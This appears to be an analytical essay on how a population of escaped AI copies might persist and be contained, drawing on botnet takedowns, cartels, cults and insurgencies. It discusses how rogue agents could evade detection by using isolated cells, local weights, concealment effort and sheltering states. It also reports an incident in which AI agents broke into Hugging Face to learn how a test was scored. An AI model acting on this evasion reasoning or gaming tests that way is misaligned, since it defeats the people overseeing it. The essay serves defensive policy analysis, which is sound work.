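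Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones's account of human networks suggests that 1,200 strangers would be slow to cooperate and prone to quarrel. These agents worked together on a large scale without family ties or years of shared danger. But not all of them joined in. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an excerpt about an agent that judged another's conduct malicious and refused to take part. A rogue population with even a few such agents would contain potential informants.

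The incident is weaker evidence about hiding. OpenAI supplied the computers, so the agents did not have to earn or steal anything to keep running, and the company could shut them down once it understood what they were doing. The message board also left investigators a long record, though it was not entirely reliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed.

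All that communication did not lead to quick detection either. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had learned on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

### Whether more labor means easier detection

Ngo expected a larger rogue workforce to be easier to find, but Greenblatt thought a full defense might still require measures that organizations would refuse to take. For example, they might have to release huge numbers of controlled AI agents, which might commit crimes, to use up the resources that rogue agents would otherwise use.

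Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish detecting a population from removing it. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing any given copy in a month. They then have about a 10 percent chance of noticing at least one of 10 copies, a 63 percent chance with 100, and near certainty with 1,000. A big population cannot stay secret for long, but the defenders would still find only about 10 of the 1,000 copies each month.

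Ngo's conclusion follows if the first discovery leads defenders to others through a shared bank account, supplier or habit. Wijk's cells are meant to prevent one discovery from leading to another. Copies could also spend some of their labor on hiding. If a population grew from 100 to 1,000 and each copy became a tenth as likely to be noticed, defenders would be no more likely than before to notice any of them.

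Hardware is harder to hide. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts. A cell of 20 servers, the size Wijk used in his calculation, would therefore need about 200 kilowatts, roughly as much as 160 American homes. An electricity company would see that on its meters, but many ordinary businesses use as much. A thousand such cells would need 160,000 chips and 200 megawatts, which would be far harder to pass off as ordinary business.

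Whether network traffic would attract attention depends on where the servers are. At the rate Wijk considered realistic, each link between servers would carry about 42 terabytes a day. Nobody outside would notice this if the servers were in the same room, but it would be extraordinary between private homes. Text messages between cells would use very little capacity, so their content or destination would be more likely than their volume to expose the cells.

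Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for a large population of big models. Small models on household devices would each use little power, and the owner of an infected device might never check it.

### What outsiders could look for

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered how people outside governments and AI companies might detect AI systems that had escaped control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). From this they listed 12 observable traces and rated each one. The table shows the five they rated most valuable and the one they rated least valuable.

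| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI disobeys or manipulates its user | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or replication across machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
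| Nonstop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The other six, all of medium value, include budget records, public code repositories and databases of AI incidents.

Only a few cloud companies run the most capable models, so an agent that uses one of these models has to send every step of its reasoning through those companies. Bollinger and colleagues call this traffic the most reliable place to detect such an agent at present.

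It would not work against an AI that runs its own weights on its own hardware, which doesn't need to contact those companies. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to local machines. A rogue AI might therefore have to choose between a stronger model that a provider could monitor and cut off, and a weaker one that it could run with less risk of detection.

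It is also unclear how outsiders would watch this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues write that doing so requires no privileged access, but they also say that the cloud providers are the ones who can see these traces and that tapping providers' traffic would go beyond open-source methods. The providers are probably better placed to watch it. Bollinger and colleagues considered replication across machines, the trace closest to a rogue AI population, the least feasible to watch for without help from regulators.

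Researchers have made more progress with published conversations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analyzed more than 183,000 of them and identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. In these incidents, people using AI systems in ordinary ways noticed something odd and shared it. This method could miss a copy hiding on a rented server, which might have no users to report its behavior.

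Bollinger and colleagues say their methods are exploratory and that nobody has validated them against real incidents, because none had been confirmed as of June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face, which came less than three weeks after they published, could provide a partial check. It was a days-long campaign to learn how a test is scored, which looks like the mismatch between effort and goal that their interviewees recommended watching for.

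### Who might shelter a rogue AI

An AI that a government could direct and switch off at will would not be rogue. A government that sheltered a rogue AI would be tolerating a system it did not command, much as the Taliban tolerated al-Qaeda.

Some governments might shelter a rogue AI without meaning to, because they have no inspectors who can recognize an odd data center. Others might prefer not to look, or might keep their rules on chips loose to attract AI talent, as Wijk suggested. A government under sanctions, such as North Korea's, might shelter one in exchange for a share of stolen money or free skilled labor. A rival of the country where the AI was developed might want to study its weights, or might welcome the trouble it causes for others.

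Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give reasons to doubt that states would shelter a rogue AI. They argue that a state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers every other state, and that nations share an interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. They also expect governments to use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers to sabotage AI projects that threaten them. A state known to host a rogue AI could fear the same treatment. For example, the Taliban lost power within months of September 11 because they had sheltered al-Qaeda.

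That argument is about AI capable enough to threaten a state's survival. A rogue AI that mostly defrauded foreigners would worry its host much less, and some governments already tolerate hackers who don't target the country's own citizens. But the host would have less power over an AI than sponsors usually have over insurgents. The host could cut off the electricity, but the AI might already have sent copies abroad or hidden some in the host's networks.

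The governments with the least to lose from sheltering a rogue AI tend to have few advanced chips because of sanctions and export controls. Most countries with large data centers depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so they would risk a great deal by sheltering a rogue AI. Without a major power's backing, it would probably find it much easier to get shelter for a few dozen servers than for the thousands it would need to compete with an AI company.

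## Takedowns of botnets, ransomware groups and illegal online services

Cybercrime offers the closest precedents for hunting a rogue AI population, because software carries out much of the crime and runs on rented or hijacked machines. It is also easier to measure than guerrilla war or the drug trade, since infected computers and attack traffic leave records that outsiders can count.

A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone can control remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. In a takedown, police or companies try to disable such an operation by seizing or blocking the servers and web addresses it depends on.

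### How a takedown works

The police action against the Emotet botnet in January 2021 followed the usual steps. Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and spread mainly through email attachments. Its operators later rented out access to infected computers to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware. According to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), the botnet relied on several hundred servers around the world.

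Police first took control of those servers. On the servers in their own countries, they replaced the malware with a file they had written. Infected computers then downloaded the file in an update that Emotet's operators had already scheduled, as the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains. The file cut each computer off from the operators but did not remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet.

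Police also went after the people involved. In Ukraine they raided a residence and identified two participants, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

The FBI then told more than 20 American hosting companies which addresses on their networks the criminals had compromised, and alerted authorities in more than 50 countries. Investigators had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. National computer emergency teams received information so they could warn victims and start cleaning their machines.

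Taking control of a botnet's servers can cut off a huge number of infected computers within days, but cleaning up those computers often takes much longer because it depends on each owner taking action.

### Conficker, a botnet without a master

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a weakness in Windows. Microsoft had just released a fix, but a third of computers still lacked it in January 2009. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 new web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250, because the attackers could take command by registering just one.

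A group of companies and researchers managed this for most of early 2009. They directed the addresses to their own servers, known as a sinkhole, and logged every computer that made contact. Two small mistakes in March let the attackers reach part of the botnet and update it to generate 50,000 addresses a day. In April, the attackers used these machines to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. Police arrested several people linked to the scheme in 2011, when most of the botnet was already out of the attackers' control.

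*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's logs to study what happened to the botnet after its operators lost it, comparing infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The study counted the internet addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour, because over a longer period the same computer could appear under several addresses.

Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders had taken over most of the addresses. The worm could copy itself without instructions, and it probably stopped growing because it was running out of vulnerable computers. Infections then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended.

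A fall of 37 percent a year is about 0.9 percent a week, which in the growth model is the removal rate minus the rate of any new infections. At that pace, a million infections would take about 18 months to halve and about 30 years to fall to a single machine. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that Asghari thought the remaining victims "might remain infected forever."

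Seven countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programs to speed up cleanup by helping internet providers warn customers and remove infections from their machines. Infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. With only seven countries, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have been visible.

The programs in Germany and the Netherlands had sent the Conficker data to internet providers, according to participants. The providers may have decided that a neutralized botnet wasn't worth the expense. Two North American providers that did warn customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were apparently slower than average to replace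 their computers.

The leftover infections did little direct damage because the worm could spread by itself but needed instructions to commit new crimes, and defenders held the web addresses where it looked for them. The infected machines still weren't safe, since Conficker had disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs. About 15 percent of the IP addresses in a later botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6 percent when Asghari and colleagues compared the two day by day.

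### Emotet and LockBit come back

Police cut off the computers infected with Emotet, but enough of the people behind the botnet stayed free to rebuild it. Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) reports no sign of new activity between the aftermath of the January takedown and November 15, when infected emails appeared again.

Other criminals helped Emotet return. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) reports that computers in another botnet, TrickBot, began downloading Emotet's code. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attributed the return largely to the operators of the Conti ransomware, who had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks and wanted to resume the partnership.

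Emotet's control servers recovered before its network of infected computers did. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* found a steady base of control servers from November 2021 but relatively few infected machines until mid-January 2022. By early March, Emotet had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022).

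That is 8 percent of the 1.6 million that police had counted before the takedown. The earlier count covered more than nine months and the later one less than four, so the true difference is probably smaller, but the new botnet was still well below its old size. The takedown kept the botnet quiet for nearly ten months and reduced its activity for at least a few more.

Quiet periods do not always mean that defenders have succeeded. Emotet's operators took another break from July to November 2022 and then returned with hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*.

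LockBit is a ransomware group that supplies its software to other criminals, called affiliates, who break into companies and share the ransoms with the group. In February 2024, an international police operation called Cronos took over LockBit's website and many of its servers. The group was back online a week later (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*).

The numbers of active affiliates and attacks are better measures of LockBit's recovery than the return of its website. In May 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation and has an interest in showing success, said that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's average monthly attacks in the UK had dropped by 73 percent. It also said the group was listing old victims on its new site to look busier.

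The police tried to ruin LockBit's reputation as well as its servers. They used the group's own website to publicize what they had found, and in May 2024 they named its alleged leader, a Russian called Dmitry Khoroshev. Affiliates who kept working with LockBit had to wonder what the police knew about them. But the group survived, and it released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025, 19 months after the takedown.

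### Websites that sell attacks

Emotet and LockBit are single cases, and much of the evidence about them comes from security companies and police. Researchers have better data on websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it can't function. Customers typically pay $10 to $20 a month and often use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games. Police have acted against these sites repeatedly, so researchers can compare different police methods.

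*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) drew on five years of records from decoy servers, which imitate the machines that attackers exploit to amplify their traffic, and on the running attack totals that the websites advertised to customers. The researchers used the decoy data to estimate how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the upward trend, and then looked for periods with far fewer. Vu and colleagues used a similar method, with more data sources, to study two waves of website seizures in 2022 and 2023.

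| Intervention | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a hacker forum, closes its section for attack sellers | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a court sentences a man linked to one seller | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police take down one large seller, Webstresser | 21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet | 40% | 8 weeks |
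| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 web addresses | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more | No clear effect | – |

The broadest actions tended to have the longest-lasting effects. After police removed Webstresser, customers could go elsewhere, but when a popular forum stopped carrying advertisements, it became harder to find any seller. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146 percent for about four weeks, apparently in reprisal.

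The results for 2016 to 2018 may somewhat overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues first found the dips and then matched them to events in the news, which makes it easier to attribute a dip to an event that didn't cause it. The evidence in the table is weakest for court sentences. Courts passed at least six relevant sentences during the period, and only two of them coincided with a significant global fall. Collier and colleagues concluded that sentencing had no consistent effect.

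The 2022 action shows how quickly sellers can rebuild. Of the 48 services that police seized that December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Many operators bought a similar web address and gave subscribers a few extra days to make up for the interruption. The following May, police seized 11 services, including nine they had seized before. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Operators were also moving away from US firms, which had registered 88 percent of the addresses seized in the first wave but only 69 percent in the second.

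The sites that returned after the first wave had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new sellers took over the business or that customers switched to other services and methods. The police had damaged many of the sellers but had not reduced demand, as happened with the Medellín cartel and cocaine.

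Even the six-week drop may not have been entirely due to the police. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four main data sources also showed a significant decline in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

### Customers, reputation and payments

Some of the cheapest measures targeted customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for attack services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on US targets kept rising. UK attacks began to grow again after the campaign ended. The comparison with the US makes this stronger evidence of an effect than a dip after a court case, although other differences between the two countries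 could have contributed.

In the 2022 operation, the agency also set up fake attack services that showed a warning to anyone who tried to register. The sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but they gave customers a reason to distrust every unfamiliar seller. Hackers on one forum warned each other about police traps. Vu and colleagues also found that far fewer people believed these services were legal than five years earlier.

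Blocking payments had some effect too. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study of vDOS, a large seller that lost its access to PayPal. Only 11 percent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, though the service probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

This only partly supports Ngo's claim that a rogue AI's payments for compute would be relatively easy to block. Most of these customers were casual users who gave up when paying became inconvenient, while an AI that needed to pay for its servers would have a much stronger reason to learn to use cryptocurrency.

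### What remains without a human operator

The Conficker and Emotet cases suggest that serious harm depended more on the operators than on the infected machines. Conficker did little further damage after it lost its operators, even though it still had hundreds of thousands of machines. Emotet lost its machines, but enough of its operators and allies remained for it to return within a year. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the simple explanation is that the software could not choose targets, find partners or repair its own servers.

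A capable rogue AI could do at least some of those things. Cutting its copies off from a central server might make it harder for them to cooperate, but each copy could keep working as its own operator. Conficker's long and mostly harmless survival is therefore weak evidence that leftover copies of a rogue AI would be harmless.

Many of the police's other methods also relied on human fears. Some attack sellers quit after the 2022 seizures, and one wrote that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable. Criminals left LockBit after the police exposed it. An AI would not fear prison, though the people it dealt with might. If it sold illegal services, police could use advertisements and fake sites to scare away its customers, and could threaten anyone who bought chips for it. These measures would be much less effective against an AI that stole money and hijacked computers instead.

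Other findings would apply even without human operators. Software can keep spreading after its creators lose control of it. Owners can leave machines infected for years, whatever is running on them, and an AI could buy a new web address at least as fast as a teenager running an attack service. But police used Emotet's own update system to cut infected computers off from its operators, and rogue AI copies that all trusted updates from one source would have the same weakness. They could refuse shared updates, but improvements would then be harder to spread.

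How long a takedown would set back a rogue AI population would depend heavily on how fast the copies could spread again. Suppose the population doubles every week and has plenty of machines available. Removing 40 percent of the copies would set it back by about five days. Removing 92 percent, which is apparently how much smaller Emotet was in March 2022 than before its takedown, would set it back by less than four weeks. If the population took three months to double, the delays would be about two months and eleven months.

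## What keeps a surviving group's harm limited

A takedown that sets a rogue AI population back by a few weeks helps little if the copies can do terrible damage once they recover. The optimistic argument therefore depends on its second premise, that groups nobody can destroy still do only limited harm. Many such groups do limited harm, but for different reasons. Some would kill on a huge scale but don't know how. Others need the people they might harm, fear how the state would retaliate, or want something that mass killing would not get them. A government that misidentifies what limits a group may not notice when that limit disappears.

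### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of skill

The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill far more people than it did. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded it in the 1980s and taught that his followers would survive an apocalyptic war. In 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost. The cult then set out to make weapons of mass destruction.

Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that most armed groups lack. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, assets that many estimates put at hundreds of millions of dollars, and members with degrees in chemistry, biology and medicine. Japanese police were also reluctant to investigate a registered religion.

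*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) traces what went wrong with the cult's weapons, drawing on accounts from key insiders, some of whom were on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The biological program failed completely. In 1990 members sprayed what they took to be botulinum toxin from trucks, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. In 1993 they pumped anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbors complained of the smell, but the strain was one that vaccine makers use because it is almost harmless. *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* (Bleek) calls this the most extensive biological weapons program found outside a government, and concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult.

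Chemical weapons were easier for the cult to make than biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, presenting the study, said a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult's chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, but the plant it built to produce about 70 tons of it never worked properly. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were hearing a land dispute against the cult. Eight people died, and the police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

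In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum Shinrikyo's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. That March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new, impure batch. Five members carried the liquid onto five subway trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrellas. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. With purer sarin and a proper sprayer, it could have killed many more.

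Two days later, some 2,500 police raided the cult's buildings. They arrested Asahara in May, and Japan executed him and twelve followers in 2018. But in 1997 a government commission declined to dissolve the cult, judging that it was no longer a clear danger. Its successors, Aleph and smaller offshoots, still have roughly 1,600 members in Japan. They recruit and collect money. They also accept inspections under a law that parliament passed to monitor them, and they have not carried out another attack.

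The group survived and its harm stayed limited, as the optimist would predict, but before 1995 only its poor technique and bad luck kept the death toll down. Its successors may have behaved well because they lost the chemists, because they were inspected, or because they had a real change of heart, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

People also overestimated how quickly others would succeed where Aum had failed. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that senior American figures at the time predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist group has managed one on the scale they feared. Such attacks were evidently harder to carry out than they looked to people who had mostly studied the instructions for making the weapons.

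A rogue AI might face the same barrier for a while. It could know more chemistry than anyone in Aum, but it would still need a robot, or a person it had hired or deceived, to do the physical work. Its other handicaps would be smaller than Aum's. Aum's sarin depended heavily on one talented chemist, while any copy of an AI that learned a technique could teach the other copies. The barrier would protect people only until an AI gained the abilities it lacked, and AI models gain abilities much faster than cults do.

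### Needing civilians and customers

Guerrillas who live among villagers depend on them for food, shelter and warning of patrols. They also need the villagers not to tell the army where they sleep. A group that kills and robs too freely gives villagers a reason to inform on it, so even a cruel commander may restrain his men.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq turned local tribes against it. Its branch near Sinjar collected receipts partly to stop its fighters from robbing the locals, but the group also murdered tribal leaders and pushed into their smuggling businesses. In September 2006, sheikhs around the city of Ramadi organized against it and began working with the American forces they had recently been fighting. By 2008 the United States was paying roughly 100,000 Iraqis, most of them Sunni Arabs, to guard their own neighborhoods, and the group had lost nearly all its territory in western Iraq.

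Dependence restrains a group only toward the people it depends on. The white government of Rhodesia started Renamo, a rebel army in Mozambique that later lived on South African support. This foreign backing allowed Renamo to survive while terrorizing villagers.

Traffickers need customers, open ports, working banks and truck drivers, so a cartel has good reason not to wreck the economy it depends on. But most customers of Mexico's cartels live in the United States, so the cartels' need for customers does little to protect the people of Sinaloa. It also does little to protect individual customers, because a business can lose a very large number of them before it runs short. Synthetic opioids, mostly illegal fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 Americans in each year from 2021 to 2023, and the trade continued because enough buyers remained.

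A rogue AI would depend on human society for electricity, network connections and replacement chips. If it understood this, it would have a strong reason not to cause a general collapse, at least until machines could supply these without people. This would still allow a great deal of harm, because the AI would need the goodwill of only the few people who hosted its servers or did tasks for it. If it lived on stolen money, its victims would have no more power to restrain it than Mozambican villagers had to restrain Renamo. A clumsy AI might also destroy something it needed without realizing it.

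### Punishing violence more than trafficking

Most drug traffickers keep quiet, run away or surrender rather than fight the police, as the political scientist Benjamin Lessing points out in *Making Peace in Drug Wars*. He asks why some cartels nevertheless go to war with the state, and why crackdowns increase this violence in some places and reduce it in others. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing 2013) reports that over about six years, crackdowns drove a ninefold rise in violence between cartels and the state in Mexico, while such violence fell by two-thirds in Brazil.

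His explanation is about the price of bribes. Cartels want officials to leave them alone, and rarely want to replace the government. They get their way by offering money and threatening murder at the same time. Suppose an official charges $100,000 to let a shipment through, but a cartel known for killing officials can get the price down to $60,000. Its reputation is worth $40,000 a shipment. A general crackdown makes officials' protection more valuable, so they charge more, and the cartel gains more by frightening them.

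A cartel's incentive to use violence depends on how the state responds. If soldiers will raid the cartel just as hard however it behaves, killing officials brings little extra punishment. If each murder brings additional raids that cost the cartel $70,000 a shipment, it does better to pay the full bribe and avoid violence. Lessing calls the second policy conditional repression. The state still acts against trafficking but saves its harshest treatment for those who use violence.

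For years, police in Rio de Janeiro stormed gang-controlled neighborhoods whether or not the gangs resisted. Under a new program that began in 2008, they announced many of their operations in advance and used much less force against gangs that withdrew quietly. In Mexico, by contrast, President Felipe Calderón sent the army against all the cartels at once, starting in late 2006. By Lessing's count, cartel-related violence killed about 75,000 people over the next six years.

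The comparison is suggestive, but it involves few countries, and their governments did not choose their policies at random. Most of those 75,000 people probably died in fighting between cartels, and a policy that punishes attacks on officials would not necessarily have saved them. Rio's results did not last, either. The program ran short of money and discipline, and shootouts became common again. Lessing thinks that the principle extends beyond attacks on the state to other kinds of criminal behavior, according to InSight Crime's *Can Governments Deter Violence Committed by Crime Groups?*

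Conditional policies have worked well where governments tried them, and Lessing asks why they are not more common. Leaders may not see that an indiscriminate crackdown can start a war, or may care more about other things. A president who has promised to wipe out the drug trade is also in an awkward position if he announces that he will go easier on peaceful traffickers. The threat to use extra force against violent groups has to be believable too, and *What reduces drug-trafficking-related violence?* notes that a government that expects to be out of office in a few years may struggle to convince them. The government must also direct that force at the group responsible. If the army attacks every cartel whenever killings rise, one cartel can commit murders and let its rivals share the punishment.

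A rogue AI that expected defenders to delete it whatever it did would be in the same position as Calderón's cartels. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues more generally that an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing to lose, so threatening it with further punishment achieves very little.

Conditional repression of rogue AI would mean hunting the copies that hurt people before other copies and with more effort. This would deter harm only if the AI cared whether its copies kept running and defenders knew which population had caused the damage. Both are doubtful. A violent variant could imitate a quiet one, and a test that recognized violent copies might also flag harmless relatives with the same flaws. Defenders would also have to leave some rogue copies alone on purpose, even though the next improvement in detection might let them remove every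 one. The AI could foresee this, so it would have little reason to trust defenders to keep sparing the quiet copies.

### Limited aims and settlement

A government can often make peace with a group that wants something specific by giving it part of what it wants. Salib and Goldstein use a standard bargaining example to show why. Two sides want the same stock of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the stock. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent of the original stock from fighting. Because a deal avoids the destruction, they can divide the stock so that each gets more than 40 percent, and both would prefer any such division to war.

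A settlement works when the sides can divide what they are fighting over, such as land, money, seats in parliament or the release of prisoners. A narrow demand also leaves the government with most of what it values. A group that wants the government or a whole people to disappear leaves nothing to divide. Jones and Libicki found that terrorist groups that ended fully most often did so through politics, but that religious groups, which tend to have sweeping goals, rarely achieved them.

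In El Salvador, a left-wing guerrilla alliance called the FMLN fought the government from 1980 to 1992, in a war that killed about 75,000 people. In November 1989 the guerrillas fought their way into the capital, but no popular uprising followed, and it became clear that neither side could win. By then the FMLN had largely given up on a revolutionary state. It settled for a smaller army, a new civilian police force and the right to compete in elections, while the government kept its economic system. The FMLN won the presidential election in 2009.

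Even that success involved cheating. The FMLN had told United Nations observers that it had handed over its weapons, but one of its factions had kept a large arsenal in Managua, Nicaragua. The observers discovered it by accident in May 1993, when an explosion exposed it. The FMLN then admitted to more hidden stores, and the UN oversaw their destruction. The peace still held, probably because both sides by then had a lot to lose from a new war.

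Nobody knows what a rogue AI would want, so it is hard to say whether its aims would be limited. Even a narrow aim might not limit the harm much. By METR's account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test scored their work. An aim that could be fully met would be more reassuring. Guerrillas who want a province can stop when they have it, but an AI that wants as much money or computing power as possible has no such stopping point. Copies of the AI might also come to want different things, and a settlement with some would not bind the others.

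### Offering AIs a deal

In a proposal first posted in 2024, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should give advanced AIs something to lose by letting them make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Their argument is based on human safety, so it does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

They begin with a simple game between humans and an AI whose goals conflict. The numbers represent how much each side gets.

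| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. A promise not to attack would not solve this, because no court could enforce the promise after one side had destroyed or disempowered the other.

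Promising AIs that nobody will delete them does not reliably solve the problem either. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the promise works only if obeying gives the AI a payoff of more than 1,000 and still leaves humans with more than 3,000. That is possible if a surprise attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. Every concession also leaves humans worse off, so the AI has reason to suspect that they will take it back.

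Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a deal that small, and the two sides can make another the next day. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein also cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

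In Salib and Goldstein's example, peace beats attack only if the two sides discount later gains, or value them less than earlier ones, by less than about 0.06 percent a deal. That is roughly 3 percent a year if they trade weekly. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were necessary. But if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and peace never beats attack. Bigger gains from trade would relax this limit, but an AI that thought humans had even a small chance each week of finding and deleting it would discount the future heavily. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade offers larger gains, because neither side wants to risk trusting the other and being wrong.

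They also argue that rights matter only for moderately powerful AIs. In their view, a weak AI poses little threat with or without rights, and a nearly all-powerful one would have no need to trade. The rogue AIs that Wijk described in 2024, which could survive but not take over, don't fit the model well. Such an AI could not win everything with a surprise attack, so it could not get the 5,000 that makes attacking attractive. It might prefer to hide, and the question would then be whether a legal income was worth more to it than a criminal one.

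Some rogue AIs might have bank accounts and customers, and so have property that a court could seize. Fines and confiscation would then have some force against them. Salib and Goldstein propose making an AI's legal rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become more dangerous, which would be a form of conditional repression.

But a deal with a rogue population would be very hard to verify. An AI that promised to keep no hidden copies could break that promise with one disconnected drive, which would be far easier to hide than the FMLN's arsenal. It is also unclear which copy could agree to terms for the rest, or which would be penalized if another broke them. A government that promised not to delete the copies could likewise change the law once it had found them all. Such a deal would also reward escape, so it would probably be wiser to offer these terms to AIs that had not yet escaped.

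### Rare attacks and long containment

The label "non-catastrophic" describes only what a surviving group has done so far. Al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of two American embassies killed 224 people and were its deadliest attack until September 11, 2001, when it killed almost 3,000.

Jumps like this are less surprising when attack sizes have a heavy tail. *Modellers claim wars are predictable* (Gilbert, 2009) reports that a team led by the physicist Neil Johnson collected data on more than 54,000 violent events in nine insurgent wars. In all nine, the frequency of attacks fell with size in a similar pattern, close to a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Under this power law, the frequency of attacks with exactly x casualties is proportional to x^−2.5, so an attack with 10 casualties is about 316 (10^2.5) times as common as one with 100.

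For planning, the chance of an attack of a given size or larger is more useful. To get it, one adds up all the larger sizes, which lowers the exponent by one:

P(size ≥ x) = (x/m)^−1.5

Here m is the size of the smallest attack counted. The probability that an attack is at least 100 times that size is 100^−1.5, or 1 in 1,000. If m is 10 deaths, one in every thousand attacks that kill at least 10 people will kill at least 1,000. Under the same formula, those attacks account for about a tenth of all deaths. A bell curve fitted to ordinary attacks would put their probability near zero.

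Each attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 100 times the threshold, but the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number of attacks. The table gives this cumulative chance, assuming that the attacks are independent and nothing else changes.

| Attacks above the threshold each year | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |

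A government could hold a group to 50 such attacks a year, see no disaster for a decade, and still be more likely than not to see one in the next two decades. Reducing the number of attacks lowers the yearly risk proportionally, but unless the group is eradicated, the total risk keeps growing for as long as it exists.

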